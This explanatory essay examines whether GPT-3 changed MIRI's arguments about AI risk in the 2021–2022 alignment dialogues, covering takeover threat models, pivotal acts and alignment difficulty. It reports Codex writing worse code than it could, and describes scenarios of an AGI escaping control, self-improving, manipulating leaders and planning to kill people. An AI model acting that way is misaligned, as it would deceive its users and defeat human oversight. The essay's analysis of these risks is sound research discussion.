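# Whether language-model progress changed MIRI's view of AI risk in the 2021–2022 alignment dialogues

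## The conversations, the people in them and what was in dispute

In the autumn of 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent about three months arguing with researchers from other groups about whether advanced AI would destroy humanity. They argued mostly on a chat server that MIRI had set up, and MIRI then published the logs. Both sides thought it would be very hard to align an arbitrarily capable AI (to get it to do what its builders intend), but they disagreed about whether anyone would have to. One piece of evidence in dispute was GPT-3, a text-predicting program from the company OpenAI, which could reason a little and did not seem to have goals. MIRI's view consisted of several claims, so whether GPT-3 and its successors changed it depends on which claim one means.

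### Who took part, and when

Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, did most of the talking on its side. Soares, then its executive director, moderated and sometimes restated an argument he thought had been overlooked. Richard Ngo of OpenAI was the first to debate them. Paul Christiano had left OpenAI earlier that year and founded the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit. Rohin Shah was a researcher at DeepMind, Google's sister company for AI, and wrote a newsletter on alignment research. Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had awarded MIRI $7.7 million the year before. Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Beth Barnes of OpenAI and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, joined parts of the discussion.

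In its index of the conversations, MIRI gives these dates, all in 2021:

| Dates | Main speakers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Sept. 5–12 | Ngo, Yudkowsky | What an AI would have to do to save the world, and how hard that AI would be to align |
| Sept. 14 | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Whether Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence yields predictions |
| Sept. 14–24 | Christiano, Cotra, Shulman, Yudkowsky | Whether AI progress will be gradual or sudden |
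| Sept. 18–20 | Soares, Tallinn, Yudkowsky | How a very capable AI might think |
| Sept. 23–Oct. 2 | Many | How to forecast technology at all |
| Sept. 25–Oct. 4 | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Ngo's own written case; scientific reasoning |
| Oct. 19–Nov. 27 | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Near-term predictions; the evolution of human intelligence |
| Nov. 6–14 | Shah, Yudkowsky | Why good behavior might carry over to new situations less readily than ability does |

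Publication began in mid-November 2021, while the last exchanges were still going on. The Alignment Newsletter (2022) carried Shah's summary of the Ngo debate in January, and MIRI posted the final log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), on its blog on March 2. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe, and Christiano replied the same month with a list of agreements and disagreements. All of this came before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so the participants were arguing about language models that few people outside the field had used.

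### What a language model could do in autumn 2021

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Engineers train it on text written by people. At each position, training slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more likely. This lowers the average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$, called the loss. The loss doesn't depend on what happens in the world after someone reads the text, which is a large part of why people could see GPT-3 as a reasoner without goals.

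*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described how OpenAI built GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with some from books and English Wikipedia. It could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, and its parameters stayed fixed during use. To get a translation, a user typed an instruction or a few worked examples, and GPT-3 continued the pattern.

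GPT-3 was close in design to its predecessor, GPT-2, and differed mainly in being more than 100 times larger. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-2 mostly lacked the ability to pick up a task from a few examples. Yudkowsky called this kind of progress, in which engineers make the same sort of network larger and train it longer, "Stack More Layers". Participants in the discussion recorded in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and more text, and several expected the trend to continue well past GPT-3. Loss fell smoothly with size across the models that Brown and colleagues trained, but particular skills appeared less evenly. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half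 the time, while the full model was almost always right.

GPT-3 scored 80% on three-digit addition and about 10% on five-digit addition. To check whether it had memorized the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found 17. Many of the wrong answers also looked like failures to carry a one, a mistake people make when working out a sum. GPT-3 beat the average college applicant on a set of SAT analogy questions, 65% to 57%. When about 80 Americans tried to tell its short news articles from real ones, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

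GPT-3 also failed at things a child can do, such as reversing the letters of a word. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge, and it did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another. Over long passages it lost coherence and contradicted itself. Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, could not tell how far it learned a new task from the examples in its prompt and how far it recognized a task from its training. They also doubted that enlarging a pure text predictor would work indefinitely, and suggested adding training on human judgments or by reinforcement learning, in which a system gets rewards for what it does. MIRI likewise doubted in 2021 that size alone would be enough.

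By the time of the chats, OpenAI had also built Codex by further training a GPT model on 159 gigabytes of public computer code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested it on 164 short programming problems they had written by hand, checking its answers with automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% on a single try, where GPT-3 solved none, and with 100 tries per problem it found a working answer to 70.2%. Performance again improved predictably with size. The loss fell in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.13, so ten times the parameters cut it by about a quarter. But Codex did poorly on long instructions. Each extra step in a chain of simple text operations cut its success rate by a factor of two or three, whereas a programmer who can chain two such steps can chain ten.

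Chen and colleagues also found that when a user's code contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was able to, even if the user had asked for correct code. The gap was wider in larger models. They called this an alignment failure because the model had the ability to write better code and did not use it for the user's benefit, and they expected such failures to get worse with scale. The case was small and harmless, but it means the record on language models in 2021 was not uniformly reassuring.

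### What MIRI had argued before

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, which originally aimed to speed up AI development. Yudkowsky soon came to think that an AI smarter than people could endanger them, and by the middle of the decade the institute was working on that risk. His best-known early argument was that an AI good at AI research could make itself smarter, use the added intelligence to improve itself again, and so far surpass humans within weeks or even hours. He called this "foom".

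In late 2008 he defended the idea in a long exchange of blog posts with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to build tools that improve its own tools, keep the best ones secret, and take over the world once it is strong enough. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but despite this large head start, it lost most of its funding within a few years and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a powerful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community, so no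 single team or AI is likely to get far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky answered that much depends on how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own design. He thought this was why human brains, unlike Engelbart's laboratory, had taken over the planet. By his later account, he and Hanson had also disagreed about how general an AI's abilities would be. Hanson expected AI to need separate training for many separate domains, and Yudkowsky pointed out that people design cars without a part of the brain for car design.

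Neither of them had dwelt on the possibility that engineers might make a lot of progress just by using far more computing power for training. Yudkowsky admitted that oversight in September 2021, but he did not withdraw the argument about self-improvement. He said it had always been about how an AI would advance from a high level of ability, not how it would reach human level.

### Five claims that go under one name

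The logs use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can learn and reason across most domains at least as well as people. They also use "pivotal act", Yudkowsky's term for a single large action, done with an AI, that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky never laid his position out under the following headings, but it contains at least these claims:

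- The route claim is that enlarging GPT-style models would probably not be the first path to AGI.
- The speed claim is that AI would pass quickly from roughly human ability to ability sufficient to destroy the world.
- The pivotal-act claim is that no AI weak or non-agentic enough to be safe could prevent others from building a dangerous one ("agentic" was Ngo's word for pursuing large goals over long periods).
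- The generalization claim is that training which makes an AI very good at hard tasks will by default also give it dangerous abilities.
- The alignment-difficulty claim is that current methods are far from making a very capable AI safe on the first attempt that matters.

If the first AGI turned out to be a much larger GPT-3, the route claim would be false, and Yudkowsky would have been wrong about something he had said publicly. But that AGI might still quickly surpass human ability, and its makers might still have no idea how to align it. If millions of people used a chatbot for years without great harm, that would be evidence about how well current methods work on chatbots. It might also count somewhat against the alignment-difficulty claim, though that claim is about a later system whose first serious failure would leave no chance to try again. The chatbot's safety record would have almost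 no bearing on the pivotal-act claim, because a harmless chatbot does not stop anyone from building something worse.

The claims partly depend on each other, though. A slow climb through human-level ability would refute the speed claim. It would also give researchers years to practice on systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, which should make them more likely to succeed on the attempt that matters. The generalization and pivotal-act claims are more closely linked. If training could produce a superb AI alignment researcher that lacked the skills and drive to take over, that AI might be both safe and strong enough to matter. Ngo hoped for something like this, and he brought up GPT-3 mainly to challenge the generalization claim, because it did some reasoning without being very agentic.

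Yudkowsky set a low bar for success. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal act with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. When he called alignment difficult, he meant that humanity was not on course to manage even that. Whether a chatbot's answers are polite, rude or biased is therefore only weak evidence for or against his position.

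### How to read the logs

MIRI describes the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited and posted them, and Matthew Graves helped with the formatting, according to Bensinger's *2021 MIRI Conversations*. The editors mostly fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, but they also moved some messages so that answers followed questions. People often typed at the same time, and some added comments weeks later, so a log from September can contain a remark from November.

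The exchanges with Ngo are also lopsided, and the early logs explain much more about Yudkowsky's view than about Ngo's. Yudkowsky came with points he wanted to make and Ngo came with questions, which Yudkowsky later noted made some of his replies look evasive. Ngo spent so much of the time probing MIRI's view that he wrote up his own separately, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021).

At the start of the first log, Yudkowsky asked readers not to summarize it by stating his main idea or key point. He said that different people get stuck in different places, that he fits his answers to the person he is talking to, and that "Eliezer replied that" would be accurate, while "Eliezer's main argument is" would be a guess about his mind. Shah's draft summary did it anyway, and Yudkowsky objected. Shah agreed to change the wording but asked whether defeating this argument would make a big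 difference to Yudkowsky's outlook, or whether it was one of several, any of which he could lose and remain just as pessimistic. The published summary refers only to "his argument in this dialogue". Judging MIRI's view against later events requires the same caution, since the view may have depended very little on an answer to Ngo that was later refuted.

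## What MIRI researchers said GPT-3 showed, 2021–2022

In the 2021 chats, Yudkowsky and Soares admitted that GPT-3 had surprised them, mostly about how fast AI was advancing and how engineers were advancing it. Neither concluded that powerful AI would be safer or easier to align than he had thought, because both considered GPT-3 a poor guide to the systems they feared.

### What they conceded

In his first debate with Ngo, on September 5, Yudkowsky said that Hanson's view, which involved separate training for each domain, did not allow for something like GPT-3. Hanson was not in the chat, so this is his opponent's account. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that a complicated design could carry skill across domains. GPT-3 had a simpler design than he had imagined and generalized more widely, so he had underestimated generality too, though less than Hanson had. Ngo accepted GPT-3 as evidence for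 Yudkowsky over Hanson. Yudkowsky's underestimate gives little reason for optimism, since if abilities spread further than even he expected, that supports the generalization claim.

Nine days later, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed why Yudkowsky had overlooked, in 2008, how far AI could get on computing power alone. Yudkowsky partly blamed the audience of the old debate. He said so many people had readily accepted Hanson's case for slow progress that he spent his effort answering it and didn't ask how progress might be faster than he thought.

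Ngo argued that one surprise had already made self-improvement matter less than Yudkowsky expected, and that another might make his current theory matter less too. That theory holds that an AI able to solve hard problems must be good at choosing outputs for their consequences. Yudkowsky agreed that an argument goes wrong if it silently assumes nothing else will matter first, and said he could plausibly be making similar mistakes elsewhere. But he still thought the self-improvement argument held for an AGI that had escaped control, and he thought it foolish to count on the next surprise being helpful. Ngo's point still has some force against near-certainty of disaster, because someone whose theory predicts disaster should become less pessimistic when he trusts the theory less, even if he can't predict the next surprise.

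When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed on October 4, Ngo asked whether GPT-3 was evidence for Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky called it "some evidence" for the view of Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI when it built GPT-3 and had since co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He thought Amodei's view was close to Christiano's, and he credited Amodei with something like an advance prediction. When Ngo asked what Yudkowsky had predicted between 2008 and 2015 about AI's abilities before AGI, he could think of little. Still, GPT-3 did not persuade him that the same design would match a human at 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times GPT-3's size. That figure echoed an Open Philanthropy forecast that used the human brain to estimate how much computation AGI would need. Yudkowsky thought this method could work no better than estimating a computer's power consumption from a brain's.

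Later that day Yudkowsky said his surprise was partly real evidence that AI was advancing faster than he had expected, and partly evidence that GPT-3's task needed shallower thinking than he had expected. The distinction is sound because people often misjudge how much thought a task takes, so the tasks that AI masters surprisingly early will tend to be ones they overrated. Many people had expected Go to need much deeper thought than it did. Driving, by contrast, looked well suited to machine learning, but the last 0.1% of road conditions proved hard to handle. Ngo and Yudkowsky never settled how large each part of the surprise was, and without some independent measure of depth, Yudkowsky could attribute any later success to the task being easy.

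Soares also admitted, in September 12 notes that appear in the first log of Ngo and Yudkowsky, that he had been surprised by GPT and by how far memorizing shallow patterns had already gone. He wrote that he might continue to be surprised, but he still predicted that such memorization would not go far enough.

### Why they thought GPT-3 was the wrong kind of system

Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as a huge number of memorized shallow patterns interacting, very unlike anything natural selection had built. He used "deep" for the patterns that let a brain that evolved for chipping handaxes and dealing with other people also prove theorems. On September 5, Ngo and Yudkowsky roughly agreed that a system has learned something shallow if it fails on a problem slightly outside its training data. Yudkowsky wanted to illustrate this test with a future GPT that could multiply 27 by 18 but could not find the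 area of a rectangle 27 meters by 18, but he admitted Codex had shown that those two problems were very close together. GPT-3 was a mixed case by this test, since it could do sums it had not memorized but failed as the numbers got longer.

Soares explained the difference in terms of plans. He wrote that GPT-3, if asked how to save the world, would not produce much detail. A big language model forced to supply the detail, he said, would produce a plan that included impossible steps, ignored the circumstances and worked against itself. He compared a workable plan to a laser, in which all the light points the same way, and expected real danger to begin with AIs that could make such plans. He expected systems like GPT-3 neither to save the world nor to destroy it before that "phase shift", so he was putting almost none of his effort into aligning them.

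On this view, GPT-3's good behavior is not reassuring, because GPT-3 is harmless for the same reason that it is useless for a pivotal act. Soares guessed that Ngo instead saw AlphaGo, GPT and the protein-folding program AlphaFold as a sign that people could save the world without laser-like plans. He thought this difference explained much of the disagreement.

### The dial argument

Yudkowsky's more specific reason to doubt that a larger GPT would be the first AGI was that GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token, with no setting to make it search further. By contrast, MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play Go, chess and video games without being given the rules, can play better with the same trained network when its operators let it search further. The network predicts what will follow from a move and how good the result will be, and the program uses those predictions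 to look ahead through many possible sequences of moves before it chooses one.

In a September 5 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky explained that "cranking up" an AGI meant running it with larger limits on its loops and on more processors. He expected the AI that kills everyone to allow something like this, as MuZero does. Nobody could make GPT-3 more dangerous that way, so he inferred that AGI was unlikely to look exactly like GPT-3. He did "not quite think" that Stack More Layers alone would be the first path to AGI, and on September 8 he added that he could be wrong. He refused to say in public what he thought was missing, for fear of helping someone build AGI, so nobody can check that part of his reasoning.

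On October 4, Ngo used the same fact to explain why he had become less convinced that AI would scale much faster than human brains did, because it was hard to make a trained network use more computing power while running. Yudkowsky replied that someone would need to invent better versions of designs with that limitation, plausibly before AGI.

Later evidence supports that reply more than the original argument. Language models had a crude dial even in 2021, since Codex solved far more of its test problems when it had a hundred tries at each. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, is a language model that reasons in writing before it answers and does better when it reasons for longer. It was trained partly by reinforcement learning, so Yudkowsky could fairly say that it was more than Stack More Layers. But it was still a GPT-style model, and engineers had added the dial without abandoning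 the design. GPT-3's lack of a dial was therefore weak support for the route claim.

MuZero came up again on November 6, when Shah and Yudkowsky discussed how a lethal AI might come about. Yudkowsky suggested imagining a scaled-up system much like MuZero. Its developers would train it on video games, computer puzzles and robot tasks, and also on predicting text and images. The games would sharpen its planning, most of which would come from sources other than text prediction. The text would teach it about people, whom it would come to understand as the things that generate text, and it would start making plans to influence them.

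Shah did not think such a sharp distinction was needed. He expected the rules of thumb inside AI systems to gradually become less shallow until they amounted to the planning that Yudkowsky feared. If he was right, GPT-3 was an early form of the dangerous kind of system, and researchers could learn from it.

### Reasoning without much agency

Ngo cited GPT-3 as evidence against the generalization claim because it could reason without being very agentic. In his September 5 exchange with Yudkowsky, he also said he would have been significantly less optimistic if engineers had needed to train networks to act in complex simulated worlds before getting any reasoning out of them.

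Ngo explained why reasoning and agency go together in humans. Our ancestors had to spend their days surviving, and genes carry so little information that each person must learn afresh what their parents knew. Yudkowsky agreed with both points, but not that GPT-3 was doing the kind of reasoning that mattered. Ngo had cited GPT-3's lack of agency as evidence against the generalization claim. Yudkowsky described it instead as a lack of deep problem-solving patterns, and gave this as his reason for suspecting that larger GPTs would not become AGI.

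Yudkowsky also said that Ngo's errors would run in a predictable direction, because people who don't know what it takes to prove a theorem will imagine that ability to be more separate from others than it is. Ngo answered that ignorance can also make people lump abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be quicker to assume that any mind must both see and hear. If ignorance can mislead in both directions, one has to look at what networks actually learn to settle the question.

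GPT-3 lost coherence in long texts, and Ngo imagined a scientific AI with the same weakness, which would do excellent work for hours or days but become confused after a week because nobody had trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky recalled that Transformer-XL, an earlier language model, had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens and then coped with about 4,000. He said that after seeing this tenfold increase, he would not be surprised by a hundredfold one. Ngo would have been a little surprised but assumed it would happen eventually, so neither of them treated a short attention span as a lasting safeguard.

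Ngo asked what would follow if AIs came to understand the world much better than people do while remaining much less agentic. Yudkowsky said it would contradict his model to learn that problems he thought were search problems were not. In a search problem, one looks for an input $x$ whose result $R(x)$ gets a high score, $S(R(x))$. For an engineer, $x$ might be a design, $R(x)$ how the finished machine behaves, and $S$ a measure of how well it does its job. This is an odd test to apply to GPT-3 or any other program, because whether something is a search problem depends on the problem and not on what solves it. Designing a machine that works, for example, looks like a search problem even if a program gets the answer from memory.

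On October 4, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a condition that events could more plausibly meet. Yudkowsky said he would be astonished if a system could invent nanotechnology (molecule-sized machines) by thinking trillions of thoughts too shallow for it to notice that humans exist, but he could not absolutely rule it out. His one reservation was that current techniques let people produce shallow thinking in larger quantities than had ever existed on Earth, and that people were looking for surprising ways to use it.

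### GPT-3 against a person at the 10th percentile

Ngo wanted something he could measure, and on October 4 he argued that AI would do scientific research better than a "village idiot" before AGI arrived. He reasoned that a village idiot has the general intelligence that Yudkowsky thought chimpanzees lack, and has much the same kind of brain as Einstein, so it would be odd if narrow AI surpassed the village idiot but stalled before Einstein. In the log of their discussion, Yudkowsky replied that he suspected AI without much general intelligence would stall below the village idiot. He admitted that the range from village idiot to Einstein was a little wider than he used to think, since DeepMind's Go programs had needed a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best players.

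Ngo thought the right prompt might get GPT-3 to produce something interesting about advanced science, which would be hard to get from a village idiot. Yudkowsky was unsure even of that, and he objected that "village idiot" suggests a damaged mind. Ngo then proposed a person at the 10th percentile of human intelligence. Yudkowsky considered that a "super high" standard and GPT-3 far below it. Ngo agreed about common sense but was less sure about abstract science, and he asked for something such a person could clearly do and GPT-3 could not. Yudkowsky suggested making sense at all, or inventing a handaxe without having seen one, and Ngo asked whether he really believed that people at the 10th percentile invent handaxes.

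Yudkowsky did predict that such a person, if paid enough, could learn to talk more cogently than GPT-3 about a narrow field. Ngo suggested testing this by giving people an economics textbook for a month, then asking them and GPT-3 what inflation is, whether printing money raises it, and how a larger supply affects prices. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks. In a fair comparison, he said, the person would read a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation, write new ones and get feedback on whether they sounded real. When Ngo asked what percentage of people could beat GPT-3's answers after a month with one textbook, Yudkowsky typed a shrug. Ngo offered 0.5, 5 or 50, and Yudkowsky replied that people can't generally pass themselves off as AIs either. He was more willing to bet that many people at the 10th percentile, if paid well, could learn to multiply six-digit numbers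 and would easily beat GPT-3 at it.

Ngo then imagined a later GPT that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky asked whether its points would be new. He thought that if it had read them on the internet, it would need only a very good memory and a little talent for paraphrase, neither of which amounts to an ability to do science. Ngo said that if the points had to be new, the test would be very hard to judge and most professors might fail it. Published papers were no better as a test. Yudkowsky first recalled hoaxers writing nonsense papers by hand, then found a news story about three MIT students who had fooled scientific journals with a program.

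Ngo did not find Yudkowsky's position unreasonable, but said it made it harder to find tests on which they disagreed. Ngo proposed measuring the quality of GPT-3's answers, while Yudkowsky's claim was about how GPT-3 produced them. Good answers to familiar questions can come from shallow or deep thinking. No score on an economics quiz would have changed Yudkowsky's mind, since he said that fluent economics had even less to do with scientific talent than a calculator's perfect arithmetic. A real discovery would have, but nobody expected one from GPT-3. His view was therefore nearly impossible to refute in 2021, though later systems could still refute it.

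Afterwards Soares suggested that Ngo and Yudkowsky's real disagreement was about how useful shallow systems would become before anything dangerous happened. Ngo moved a little toward Yudkowsky's view that day. Their discussion of what inventing nanotechnology would involve made him more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sudden jump. It also made him expect AGI later, with more time to do interesting things with narrow AI, and he thought this weighed more against Amodei's view than against Christiano's.

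### What MIRI did in the meantime

In late November 2021, Soares announced the Visible Thoughts Project. MIRI offered $200,000 for the first pieces of a training dataset for language models, and another $1 million to anyone who could produce it at scale. Writers would write long text-adventure games and annotate each passage with the thoughts behind it. MIRI wanted to find out whether a language model trained on these texts would write out its own thoughts and so become easier to understand.

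This may not be a change of mind, even though it came eleven weeks after Soares wrote that he put almost no effort into aligning shallow systems. When Yudkowsky spoke with Shah earlier that month, he had already explained why he might support such work without becoming more hopeful. He said he could think of endless ideas for making networks more transparent, that about 5% of such ideas usually work, and that he would like someone to try his. But he did not expect this to save anyone. He said better transparency would give people stronger evidence that their AI was planning to kill them, but they still would not know how to make it stop.

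On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing "Death with Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and proposed that people work to improve the odds anyway and find dignity in any improvement they made. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so doubling a very small chance earns the same dignity however small it was. At the end, an imaginary reader asks whether the post is an April Fools' joke, and he answers yes in a way that invites doubt. The post is better evidence of his mood than of any exact probability. He blamed the state of alignment research, including MIRI's own failure to find a solution. He had counted GPT-3 as a sign of faster progress, but this had plainly not made him more hopeful, and faster progress also left less time to solve alignment.

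Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published that June, used GPT-3 as an example of how little people understand the systems they build. He wrote that nobody knew what it was thinking and that its thoughts were probably very alien. He also argued that training on human words alone would probably not produce a powerful system, because words show only the surface of human thought. He made an exception for a system powerful enough to contain intelligences that were working out how humans think, but said such a system would no longer be imitating human thought.

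### Where this left the five claims

| Claim | What they conceded about it | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Route | GPT-3 was some evidence for Amodei's view, and AI was advancing faster than Yudkowsky had expected | Larger GPTs alone would probably not be the first AGI |
| Speed | AI had gained a lot of ability without improving itself, and the human range was a little wider than Yudkowsky had thought | A sufficiently smart AGI that escaped control would rapidly improve itself |
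| Pivotal-act | Nothing | Shallow systems would neither save the world nor destroy it |
| Generalization | Yudkowsky had underestimated how widely a simple design could generalize, which favors the claim | GPT-3's lack of agency showed that it was shallow, and deeper systems would be different |
| Alignment-difficulty | Not addressed, since they thought GPT-3 too shallow to count | Alignment research was far from ready for the systems that mattered |

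## The argument that no AI weak enough to be safe could stop a dangerous one

GPT-3 did not lead Yudkowsky or Soares to concede anything about the pivotal-act claim, because the claim is compatible with people building harmless AI. The claim is that harmless AI is no use once somebody else can build harmful AI. On September 5, 2021, Yudkowsky told Ngo that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. Ngo hoped for something between a rock and a machine that could kill everyone, and much of their first two debates was about whether anything in that range would be useful enough.

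### The premises

Yudkowsky gave the argument in pieces, partly in the September log of Ngo and Yudkowsky and partly in items 4 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. After one group becomes able to build an AGI that could destroy the world, several others will become able to within a few months to about two years.
2. One careless group is enough to destroy the world, and if enough groups have the ability, one of them will be careless.
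3. So someone must stop the others during that window, and this falls to whoever builds AGI first.
4. People cannot stop them unaided.
5. Any AI that could stop them could also kill everyone, so it is not passively safe (safe because it lacks the ability to do great harm).

The conclusion is that somebody must run an AI that could kill everyone, after aligning it well enough that it doesn't.

The window of three months to two years was Yudkowsky's best case. It assumed that only a few groups had AGI at first and that they chose not to scale it up far enough to destroy the world. In *AGI Ruin* he guessed that five other groups would be able to destroy the world two years after the leader could, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms that let weaker and weaker groups do it. He thought that even if every powerful group held back, this would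 only delay the disaster unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. His usual example of a careless rival was Facebook's AI laboratory, whose leaders openly scorned talk of AGI safety.

Some invented numbers show how much the argument depends on the second premise. Suppose five groups each have a 20% chance per year of destroying the world, independently of one another. The chance that the world lasts three years is $0.8^{15}$, or about 4%. If better methods and regulation cut each group's yearly risk to 2%, the chance rises to $0.98^{15}$, or about 74%. But over thirty years it is $0.98^{150}$, or about 5%. Modest improvements therefore give the world much more time, but it survives in the long run only if the risk keeps falling. The calculation would be wrong if a frightening accident at one group made all the others more careful or led governments to step in.

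Evidence from language models bears mainly on the fifth premise, because it can show how useful an AI becomes before it becomes dangerous. It also bears on the first premise, because if making a familiar kind of network larger leads to AGI, a rival needs money and chips more than secret techniques. The second and fourth premises are mostly about companies and governments, so testing language models won't settle them.

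### Melting the GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to build tiny self-replicating machines and release them into the open air to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips companies use to train large neural networks. He used the example to gauge how powerful an AI would have to be, not as a proposal, and in *AGI Ruin* he called it a mild overestimate. When considering an alignment scheme, he would ask how it could help align an AI able to shut down every GPU. He thought many clever-sounding schemes failed this test because the AI either could not do anything so powerful or would no longer be easy to align.

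The example also indicated how shocking a pivotal act would be. Yudkowsky believed that every act big enough to work lay outside the "Overton window", the range of policies that people can respectably propose. He chose an extreme example that he did not favor so that he could tell anyone who was outraged that he had no plans to do it. He said that melting GPUs would be needlessly hard to align, because the machines would have to operate all over a complicated world. He had an easier act in mind but would not name it, because it too was outside the Overton window.

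Critics therefore cannot check whether Yudkowsky's real candidate needs an AI as dangerous as the one in his example. Item 7 of *AGI Ruin* gives a more general reason for the fifth premise. He wrote that nobody had named a "pivotal weak act" because there is no such thing. He argued that if people cannot stop their rivals now, they will need an AI that can work out things they were nowhere near working out themselves, and that such an AI is dangerous.

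That inference has a gap, because an AI can accomplish what people cannot without thinking of anything they couldn't. It may be faster and cheaper, and it can run as many copies. For instance, no government could afford to have experts read the logs of every large data center, though each log might be easy to read. Yudkowsky would have to say that no amount of ordinary thinking is enough to stop a dangerous AI, which is roughly what he and Soares believed about shallow systems.

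### Seven candidates

To be a counterexample to the fifth premise, an AI would need to be both passively safe and able to stop rivals. Seven kinds of AI came up in the September log. The table's reply about protein folding uses points that Yudkowsky and Soares had themselves admitted. The other replies come from Ngo or from *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano's (2022) answer to *AGI Ruin*.

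| AI | Passively safe? | Would it stop rivals? | Yudkowsky's verdict | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | Plausibly, even if superhuman | Not with any known theorem | He would switch to it at once if a proof could save the world | Ngo: some science is barely separable from mathematics |
| Protein folder | Yes | Only if designing nanotechnology takes no other kind of thinking | It does take another kind | Shallow methods had already gone further than MIRI expected |
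| Text predictor | Yes, while shallow | Not while shallow | Predicting deep reasoning requires general intelligence | Christiano: imitating human thought may keep up with other methods |
| Alignment researcher | No | Perhaps | More dangerous than designing nanotechnology | Christiano: AI will speed up this research before it is dangerous |
| Treaty monitor | Yes, since it does little of the work | No | Countries will not accept enough monitoring | Ngo: it might let the US and China trust a joint project |
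| Persuader of leaders | No | Perhaps | This means superhuman manipulation, about the worst thing to try to align | Christiano: aligned AI can demonstrate the danger |
| Nanotechnology designer | No | Yes | Lethally dangerous, but less so than the alternatives | Christiano: other AIs will have changed the world first |

### The theorem prover

On September 5, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's theory ruled out AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said it ruled out very little. He said that if an AI could perform a pivotal act just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, he would see that as the obvious line of research and drop everything else to pursue it. He added that he still wouldn't know how to build such an AI without killing everybody.

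To explain how it might work, Yudkowsky imagined aliens who promised an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. People could then try to build a shallow AI that practiced against itself and memorized a huge number of patterns in proofs. It would never understand mathematics as abstractly as people do, but it might succeed through memory and extensive search. Yudkowsky was not sure this would work, but his theory allowed it.

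Ngo thought mathematics was closer to pattern recognition than to something like running a company. Yudkowsky answered that human mathematics is full of goals, because people prove small theorems on the way to bigger ones. But he thought engineers might put the goals in an outer program and use a network as opaque as GPT-3 for the rest. The outer program would be like the one that directs the search in AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games, and might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself. If so, he thought building a superhuman theorem prover that was not agentic would be plausible, and much easier than building the other things he thought could save the world.

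Yudkowsky's concession is large, and it means that AI proofs of famous conjectures, such as those of 2026, do not count against his view. But Ngo was thinking of an AI that understood mathematics more deeply than people do, and Yudkowsky had conceded only a shallow one. Yudkowsky also expected that a theorem prover would become able to take over the world if it got good enough, just later than other AIs would. He said that an AGI at the level of a village idiot, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would "proooobably" not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He also knew of no theorem whose proof would stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

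### From mathematics to nanotechnology

Ngo then suggested an AI that solved scientific problems, with alignment as an especially hard example. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than an AI that did mathematics, for three reasons. First, people have to read and judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. Second, the AI has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. Third, it often has to search for experiments that will show which hypothesis is right, and that search is a kind of planning.

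Ngo thought these were differences of degree. He said that some physics equations are hard to tell apart from mathematics problems, and that a file of results from a particle collider is very different from what a person sees and hears while moving around. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that an AI that only analyzed data it had not helped produce might be safer than one that ran experiments, though less safe than one that did pure mathematics. But he could not see a pivotal act it could perform.

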